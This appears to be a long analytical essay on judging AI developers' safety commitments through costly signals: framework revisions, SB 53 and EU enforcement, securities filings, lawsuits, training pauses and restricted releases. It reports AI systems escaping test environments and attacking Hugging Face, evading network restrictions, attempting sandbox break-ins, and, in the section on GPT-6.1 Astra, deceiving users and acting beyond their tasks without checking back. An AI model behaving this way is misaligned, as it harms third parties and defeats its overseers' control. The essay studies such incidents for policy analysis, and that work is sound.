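Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were lax. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. If two developers each promise to be strict unless the other is lax, and both start out strict, neither has a reason to change. But if each promises to be lax until the other is strict, both start out lax and stay there. Under the older kind of clause, though, a false rumor that one developer has relaxed its rules could lead both to do so.

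Under Version 3.0, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If there were five such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting this standard, the chance that all five did would be only 33%.

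The two promises apply when a delay would set Anthropic back relatively little, because it either has a lead to spare or faces rivals that are also being careful. They don't cover a close race against at least one careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Keeping them would therefore be only modest evidence of how Anthropic would behave under pressure. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, still included the appendix on competitors.

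Anthropic also has to judge its rivals' safeguards from the outside and admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. A developer that wanted to proceed could honestly say that the evidence about its competitors wasn't strong enough. Conditional promises would be more useful if an independent body decided when the condition applied.

### The July 2026 report on weakened commitments

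*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (WBUR, 2026) covers the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, which grades nine companies on 37 indicators. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so."

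The companies disclosed several of the most important changes, so WBUR's report that they had "quietly" backed away isn't accurate for those. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its pause commitment. Meta stated in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and OpenAI listed its new clause about rivals in its own changelog. Zhu's figures suggest that readers are likely to miss the less prominent changes.

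The index records a panel's judgment, not a count of changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the seven reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalizes developers that let customers download their models and add their own controls. These points weaken the grades more than they weaken the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

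The grades also give some idea of what a company loses by rewriting a promise. The reviewers told Anthropic to reverse its retreat but still ranked it first, with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and DeepMind, which each got a C. A customer or recruit who wanted the most careful developer would still have chosen Anthropic. When all the leading companies loosen their rules, none loses much ground to the others.

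### Telling learning from retreat

Developers reply that a framework should change as they learn. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 may not suit models that write code and act on their own, and keeping a bad test just for consistency would make nobody safer. Weakened commitments alone don't refute this. Suppose a revision changes ten rules and loosens eight of them. If a retreating developer loosens 80% of the rules it changes and a learning developer loosens 50%, the retreating developer is about 6.9 times as likely to make this revision. But early rules may have been too cautious. If a learning developer would loosen 70% of them, the ratio is only 1.3, which is very weak evidence of retreat.

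An observer therefore needs to know what the developer learned. In 2024, Anthropic extended the time between full assessments of its models from three months to six. It said the shorter schedule had made teams favor frequent tests over thorough ones. An outsider could check whether the tests improved afterwards, and if they didn't, the explanation would look like an excuse. DeepMind's removal of the "2x" would be easier to accept if the company had published evidence that doubling was the wrong measure.

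By this standard, Anthropic's case for version 3.0 is mixed. The company's difficulty in telling whether a model had crossed a threshold is a real finding about the science. But its main argument is that pausing alone would sacrifice too much and achieve too little while rivals carry on. That argument may well be correct, and the company did learn it from experience. Yet a promise to pause is valuable to others because it is supposed to hold even when pausing requires a large sacrifice. A developer that gives up the promise because the sacrifice is too large has shown that it would not have kept it under those conditions, whatever its motives.

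The replacement for the old rule also matters. Meta still requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a high-risk model, so its change may permit safe releases that the old rule would have blocked. Loosening a rule a year before any model comes close to triggering it is also less suspicious than doing so the week before a launch. Anthropic says it acted before reaching its higher safety levels, although it also acknowledges that some models had clearly approached existing thresholds.

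Good records make changes to commitments easier to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of each goal that the company has completed or significantly changed. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards by January 1, 2027. The method had to work at least as well as paying outsiders to do the same. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. It judged its own success, but readers can see that it didn't lower the target.

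A waiting period could help distinguish developers that want to escape a rule from those that have found a better test for future models. Suppose a developer could tighten a rule at once but had to announce any loosening, with supporting evidence, 60 days before it took effect. If a blocked release were worth $2 million a day, a developer trying to escape the rule would lose $120 million by waiting, while one that had found a better test for future models would lose almost nothing. The waiting period wouldn't separate them perfectly, because a developer whose rule was outdated might also have a model ready to launch. And a developer that had adopted the waiting period voluntarily could remove it in the next revision, unless somebody else had the power to stop it.

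## Duties that a regulator or court can enforce

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers for breaking their own current safety frameworks, but it doesn't stop developers from loosening them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February that most AI risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of it into law.

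A legal duty changes what an observer can learn from a promise. If the law requires developers to have a framework, having one reveals little about a developer. The contents may be more informative than before, because a developer that doesn't intend to follow a strict rule now has a reason to leave it out. But a careful developer may also leave it out, for fear of breaking it by accident.

### How California's law works

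California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes legislation, these developers also may not misstate their compliance, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

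The 30-day period starts when the developer changes the rule, so a developer could apparently loosen a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and explain the change a few weeks later. The justification helps outsiders judge the change afterwards but gives them no time to object beforehand.

An observer also has to check which document contains a promise. Zhu found that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows the law's wording on justifying changes. The framework's changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot compare them with the changelog. A developer that makes a promise in its better-known safety policy but leaves it out of its compliance document may not want a court to enforce that promise.

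An early dispute concerned the wording of a framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work on their own for long periods. A developer that writes its own rule can later benefit from loose wording.

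### What a $1 million fine can deter

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

The maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that the main duties cover, and it is trivial for the largest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, or about $21.5 million a day. At that rate, the company took in $1 million every 67 minutes.

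Even if the state caught every breach, a $1 million fine would deter only breaches worth less than that to the developer. If a blocked release is worth $2 million a day, the fine costs as much as half a day's delay. But if a court treated one episode as a hundred violations, the fines could total $100 million.

The law probably does more to raise the chance of detection. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law firm Steptoe notes that employees can sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting problems. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

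Most of this information goes to the government, not the public. The law exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from public records requests. Late amendments removed whistleblower protections for contractors and made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. A near miss can therefore go unreported, even though it may be the best warning that a developer isn't following its framework.

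Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. How well the approach works will depend partly on how much detail California requires.

### Signing the European code

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to meet these duties. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter must maintain a safety framework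 and send each update to the Commission's AI Office.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers on August 2, 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A developer with $10 billion in revenue could be fined $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. If it stood to gain $50 million from a breach, a one-in-six chance of paying that fine would be enough to deter it.

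The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included about two dozen companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Cohere. The best-known developers responded in different ways.

| Company | What it signed | Its position in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole code | Announced that it would sign the day after publication |
| Anthropic | Whole code | Praised the code's aims of transparency, safety and accountability |
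| Google | Whole code | Warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | Supported the safety rules but called the copyright rules overreach |
| Meta | Nothing | Objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act |

Meta refused to sign the code but owes the same duties under the Act, and it has to show by some other means that it meets them. xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. The Commission said that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information, so signing mostly saves paperwork for a company that plans to comply anyway. A company that hopes to do less has more reason to stay out, because signing would give regulators a detailed standard to hold it to.

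This makes a signature slightly informative, but the signatories had other motives. Google signed while criticizing the code, so it evidently judged signing less burdensome than refusing. Many smaller signatories build no model powerful enough to trigger the safety duties, so the safety chapter requires nothing of them.

Meta's refusal shows that it would rather argue with the Commission about what the Act means than accept the code's interpretation. The refusal is weaker evidence about Meta's safety practices, because a company could object to the copyright chapter alone and still refuse the whole document. xAI's partial signature is easier to interpret because, like a seller who says which of two goods is better, xAI revealed which duties it minded less. Signing in part doesn't make xAI a careful developer, and it has published no account of four revisions to its own safety framework.

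### What a company tells its investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic filed its Form S-1 Registration Statement (2026) on October 26 and an amended version on November 10.

A false claim in a registration statement carries more legal risk than one in a blog post. Once the registration statement takes effect, people who buy the shares can sue the company over a material error or omission without proving that it meant to mislead. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a reason to check the text. A misleading blog post can also lead to a securities fraud claim, but investors must then prove intent or recklessness.

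Legal liability doesn't make every statement in a securities filing equally credible. Investors sue companies for hiding risks but hardly ever for exaggerating them, so lawyers list every danger they can think of. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A careless developer with good lawyers would include the same warning, so it reveals little about Anthropic's intentions.

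In the November amendment, Anthropic warned more specifically that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. The warning protects the company against investors but exposes it to other opponents. Two days later, four advocacy groups quoted it against Anthropic in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They also quoted interviews and blog posts by other companies' chief executives, so a warning doesn't have to be in a securities filing to be used in court.

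Reassuring claims in a filing deserve more attention because they are the ones that can lead to liability if false. The safety promises a company leaves out also matter. If Anthropic expected pausing alone to cost it billions of dollars, investors would want to know, and hiding it would be dangerous. Mowshowitz read the original filing as playing down the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would take the other steps in its "Pacing the Frontier" plan only if the whole industry did. That fits the version of its safety policy that took effect in February.

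Securities law compensates investors for losses. If a developer breaks a safety promise and its share price rises, the shareholders have no loss to sue over, even if the public is in more danger.

### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. The incident led to the most serious attempts so far to hold a developer legally responsible for its safety practices. Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June.

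| Date in 2026 | Who sued | Whom | Main legal basis | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, public nuisance | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, court-ordered limits |
| September 29 | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | OpenAI | Unfair competition, computer access and fraud laws | A ban on unauthorized access to computers |
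| November 12 | Four advocacy groups | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | Court-ordered limits |
| November 16 | California | OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Civil penalties and court-ordered limits |

California's case is the most relevant for judging promises. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored earlier escapes, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

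If the court agrees, assurances that cost OpenAI nothing to make will prove expensive. California's unfair competition law allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but one campaign can contain many violations. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one on false advertising, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

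No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. The complaint about selective enforcement may be fair, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI described its oversight inaccurately. A victory for California could lead companies to describe their safety practices less often and more vaguely, which would leave observers with less information.

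LASST's lawsuit against OpenAI tests whether private groups can enforce such duties. A California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). That argument might otherwise be a developer's most natural defense. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

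These cases also show how hard it is to get information, even with legal powers. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. By mid-November, he alleges, the company had supplied little beyond public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta also had leverage because OpenAI had needed his approval to restructure in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report, describes a binding agreement from that time that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The attack still happened, so if OpenAI complied with the agreement, its terms were not enough to prevent the attack.

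In August, a month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its view, because a stricter law would also bind its rivals, and a company that expects an investigation gains from looking cooperative.

A lawsuit against a regulation can be more revealing, because a company has little reason to pay lawyers to escape a duty it would have fulfilled anyway. xAI is challenging a different California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A federal court refused to suspend the law, and xAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The challenge suggests that this law would change what xAI does, and it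 is consistent with the company's objection to the European copyright chapter.

### Whether binding agreements change conduct

Political scientists have long disagreed about how often legal commitments change behavior. In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom questioned the view that enforcement matters little because states comply with most treaties anyway. They argued that compliance may be high because many treaties require little more than states would have done without them. They called an agreement "deep" if it requires the parties to change their behavior a lot. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

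A later dispute concerned Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions such as trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that these countries imposed fewer restrictions than others. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that they might have kept payments free anyway. She used a statistical model that allowed for unobserved differences between countries and concluded that the agreement mostly screened for countries already inclined to comply, and that the legal commitment itself had little effect.

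Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered that an agreement can do both, and objected that von Stein's model relied on strong statistical assumptions. When they compared countries with similar measured characteristics, they still found that accepting Article VIII reduced restrictions. Their method can't rule out unmeasured differences, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Screening is useful in itself to an observer of AI companies. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 50 are careful and always test their models properly, while the other 50 are careless and never do. Forty of the careful developers and five of the careless ones sign a voluntary agreement to test, and the agreement changes nobody's conduct.

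| | Careful | Careless | Share that test properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 40 | 5 | 89% |
| Did not sign | 10 | 45 | 18% |

The agreement had no effect, although someone comparing the two rows might credit it with a 71-point improvement. A customer would still be right to prefer a signatory, because 89% of signatories are careful, compared with 50% of all developers. If a fine made the five careless signatories test their models too, all the signatories would comply and the gap would grow to 82 points, but the agreement would have changed the conduct of only five developers. A government that wants fewer accidents needs to know how many developers changed their conduct, even though the gap is enough for a customer choosing between them.

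California's law reduces this problem because a developer above the revenue threshold can't opt out. If large developers began testing more thoroughly in 2026 and slightly smaller ones did not, the law would be a plausible cause. But there are few developers to compare, and the Hugging Face attack gave all of them another reason to be careful that year.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection still applies because each developer decides what its own framework requires. If California published only the share of developers that followed their frameworks, the least demanding frameworks would look the most successful.

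## Giving up revenue or delaying a product

A company that holds back a model or turns down a contract seems to offer better evidence of caution than one that only promises to be careful, because it has already given up revenue. How much better depends on what it gave up, what it got in return, and whether a careless company would have done the same.

### Anthropic's delay of Claude

*Decoding Intentions*, CSET's October 2023 brief, applied the idea of costly signals to AI companies. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 appeared to set off a rush among its competitors, but Anthropic held back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, an article in The Decoder, quotes the brief's view that the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". The brief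 describes less favorably the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4 to explain the model's risks.

The brief classified Anthropic's possible loss of revenue as an installment cost. Anthropic missed sales each week it waited, and it could end those losses at any time by releasing Claude.

This loss is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many people would have used Claude if it had come out before ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success suggests that many would have. But Anthropic probably didn't foresee that success, so the loss in hindsight overstates what it knowingly gave up. Outsiders also couldn't check whether Claude was ready to sell. According to the brief, Anthropic wanted to promote industry norms rather than win market share later, but its motive is what an observer would be trying to infer from the delay.

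Helen Toner, who co-wrote the brief, sat on OpenAI's board. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, summarizes a New York Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reprimanded Toner in an email. Altman said that the brief put the company at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it, and that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight." Toner defended the brief as an academic policy paper.

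Toner says Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board (Fortune, 2024). According to The Decoder, he called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. Toner and three other directors fired him that November, but he was back within five days and she lost her seat. The paper was only one cause of the firing, since Toner says the four directors had stopped believing Altman after years of such behavior.

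Altman was right that a director's criticism carries weight. A director normally has little to gain by criticizing her own company, so people are more likely to believe her than a competitor who says the same thing.

### When a sacrifice is informative

Suppose that a delay costs a company *L* in sales that it never gets back, and brings it benefits worth *B*, such as publicity, lower computing costs or less risk of a lawsuit. A careless company, which cares only about money, delays if *B* is greater than *L*. A careful company also values preventing the harm, by an amount *H*, so it will accept a net loss of up to *H*. Only the careful company delays when

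0 < *L* − *B* ≤ *H*

This meets Spence's condition, because the careful company values preventing the harm and so has a lower net cost.

For example, a developer might delay for six weeks a model that would bring in $30 million a week. This holds up $180 million in revenue, but if three-quarters of the customers wait and spend the same amount later, the developer loses only $45 million. If the delay also saves $10 million in computing costs and brings publicity worth $40 million, the developer gains $5 million, so one that didn't care about the harm would also delay. If the publicity is worth only $15 million, the delay has a net cost of $20 million, and only a developer that cared about the harm would accept it.

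Outsiders rarely know how much revenue a company gave up or how long it delayed a product. Outsiders can usually see when a product came out, but they may have to take the company's word that it was ready earlier.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

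Anthropic gave no estimate of the sales it missed, but it promised up to $100 million in usage credits. If its prices include a profit, the credits cost it less than their face value. For example, $100 million of credits would cost Anthropic $50 million to honor if computing made up half of the price. Beyond the credits, participants paid $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic was therefore still selling the model, and to some of the largest companies in the world.

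The restriction was also short. In June, Anthropic released two new models of the same class, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, they are identical except that Fable 5, the version for general use, has limits on what it will do. The release didn't break a promise, since Anthropic had said that its "eventual goal" was to let users deploy such models safely at scale (quoted by WaveSpeed). But Anthropic gave up only about two months of general sales, and some customers who couldn't buy during those months probably bought Fable 5 later.

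Observers disagreed about why Anthropic held the model back. Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) accepted the company's explanation that the software industry needed time to prepare. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* reports a competing theory that Mythos was so expensive to run that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity for a full release until it signed new deals. Marketing is another possible motive, because a warning that a model can break into any computer also advertises its abilities. Anthropic could also have faced lawsuits if criminals had used the model for a major attack.

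These explanations are compatible. How strongly holding back the model suggests that Anthropic is careful depends on how likely a careless developer in its position would have been to do the same. Suppose that a careful developer would hold back such a model 80% of the time and a careless one with plenty of computing capacity would do so 10% of the time. An observer who was 50% confident that the developer is careful should become 89% confident after seeing it hold back the model. If a shortage of capacity would raise the careless developer's figure to 60%, the observer should reach only 57%.

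The details of the program are some evidence that Anthropic was not only short of capacity. A company with only that problem could have raised the price or put customers on a waiting list, and would have had no particular reason to favor organizations that maintain critical software. *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page document on the model's abilities and risks. This gave outsiders far more to examine than an announcement would have, though it also advertised the model.

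Some of the limits on Fable 5 are better evidence than others that Anthropic is a careful developer. The model doesn't respond to requests about security, biology or chemistry, which probably loses Anthropic some legitimate customers in those fields. It also refuses to help with distillation, which means training another model to imitate it. A careless developer would want that limit too, because it makes the product harder for competitors to copy.

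### Losses that a government imposes

The US Department of Commerce also restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then removed the restrictions on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the administration's approach as volatile. We can't infer how careful Anthropic is from any sales it lost under these restrictions, because a careless company would have lost them too.

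A company still chooses how to respond to such an order. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raises the cynics' question of why Anthropic, if Mythos was so dangerous, would release Fable at all and then fight a government that was doing what Anthropic claimed to want. The article finds the company's actions understandable, citing economic pressure. Anthropic could also have sincerely believed that Fable's safeguards were enough. Its resistance is therefore weak evidence against its sincerity, but better evidence than the lost sales, because Anthropic could have accepted the restrictions.

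### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI took several steps after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused some training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August 7 | Said it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra, citing its hacking abilities | About four weeks |
| By August 18 | Put its largest planned training run on hold | Until August 28 |
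| September 25 | Paused training of its latest models again | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| September 28 | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays" but gives no dollar figure. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Customers could keep using its existing products, so the main loss from the pauses was probably time against competitors.

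The September pause followed an incident in which an agent got around the network restrictions of its test environment and reached a public chatbot. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI said it would begin a new training run instead of restarting the one involved. Abandoning a run wastes the computing already done for it, so this was more expensive than a pause of the same length.

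Outsiders can't easily verify that a company has paused training, because training happens inside the company's own data centers. On August 14, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). An undisclosed pause brings no publicity at the time, so marketing is a poor explanation for starting one. But the company can disclose it later, when the news is most useful.

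Evaluators working inside the companies could check such claims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving them "employee-like access", and OpenAI has backed a bill that would require such evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside testers can't change a company's behavior on their own (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). They could still confirm to an observer that a run had stopped, even if they couldn't stop one themselves.

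A careless developer might also have paused in August. It would have needed to repair its test environment anyway, since another escape could bring lawsuits or damage its own systems. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Even a developer that cared only about money would want to keep its researchers, and OpenAI was losing staff. Its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other people who had led safety or alignment teams had recently left. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, calls the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but adds that more researchers would have left without it.

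A shortage of computing capacity may have made pausing cheaper, because a company can use idle training hardware to serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. OpenAI gave up revenue by doing this, but the lost subscriptions aren't evidence of care. The freeze also began weeks after the first pause, so it doesn't show that a shortage caused that pause.

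How OpenAI used the pause is better evidence than its length. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models a chance to break into the surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test, and some of the improvement may come from work that began before the pause. Even so, a developer that wanted only good publicity would have had less reason to spend the time on alignment.

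Toner approved of the pause. She argued that what matters is whether developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, "either by choice or because they have to." That is the right test for someone who wants safer models, but an observer trying to predict what OpenAI will do when it is no longer under pressure also needs to know whether it chose to pause or had to.

Later pauses may also be less informative than the first. Rosenstock's framework for signals in AI includes the question of how a signal's meaning shifts over time, especially in response to perverse incentives. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic, both reportedly preparing to go public, appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety. If investors and customers begin to reward pauses, *B* rises and careless developers will pause too.

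### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had canceled the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the cancellation by saying that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

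OpenAI still had other new products to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It also kept the base model for further research (Davis, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*), and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The loss was therefore roughly the extra sales a better model would have brought in for about a month, plus the cost of the training OpenAI could not reuse. OpenAI published no estimate of either.

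The model's faults would also have annoyed customers. A company that pays for an agent to handle its accounts doesn't want one that lies about its work or opens other applications without permission, so even a developer unconcerned about safety might shelve it as a bad product. Most of the danger from Mythos Preview was to people other than the buyer, and its skill at finding security flaws made it more attractive to many customers. Withholding it is therefore better evidence of concern for everyone else.

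Fear of liability could also explain the decision. OpenAI already faced a lawsuit from Florida and scrutiny over the Hugging Face attack. If it had released a model that its own tests had found deceptive, anyone who later sued could have used the test results against it. In that case, the law would be affecting OpenAI's conduct, which is good news for regulators but little evidence of OpenAI's own priorities.

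OpenAI cancelled the model a day before it and five other companies signed their safety accord at the White House, so the timing was convenient. But the news came out through a newspaper, which makes a planned publicity campaign somewhat less likely. If 90% of careful developers and 45% of careless ones would have shelved the model, an observer who was 50% confident that OpenAI is careful should now be 67% confident.

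### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, according to BrandsIT's *Anthropic wins its court case against the Pentagon*. The two later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

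The dispute became public in February 2026. The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which Urwin (2026) describes as an unprecedented move against an American company. The label threatened the contract, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*, it could also have barred Anthropic from working with other companies on their defense projects.

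Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin first blocked the label temporarily, finding that the government had probably violated the company's rights to due process and free speech (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). On August 27, she ruled the label unlawful. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Fortune, 2026) and ordered the government to withdraw the directives that blacklisted the company (TechSpot).

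After the ruling, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Anthropic was also fighting a separate designation, under a different law, in a federal appeals court in Washington.

This sacrifice is easier to verify than a training pause. The customer publicly confirmed what it had asked for and that Anthropic had refused, and a court examined the record. A company that cared only about money would probably have accepted the terms, unless it expected the refusal to attract enough staff and customers to offset the loss. At least one competitor, Google, continued to work with the military. The Information's *Applied AI* reports that Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon despite opposition from employees. The terms are secret, so the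 deal doesn't show that Google accepted the uses Anthropic had ruled out.

How much Anthropic chose to lose is less clear. When it first insisted on its limits, it knowingly risked the contract, but it may not have expected the government to impose a penalty that no American company had faced before. Anthropic could probably have reduced the resulting loss by giving in, however, so keeping the limits after the penalty was also a choice, and a more expensive one than the original refusal. If Lin is right that officials were punishing public criticism, a quiet refusal might have cost Anthropic only the contract.

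### One principle at a time

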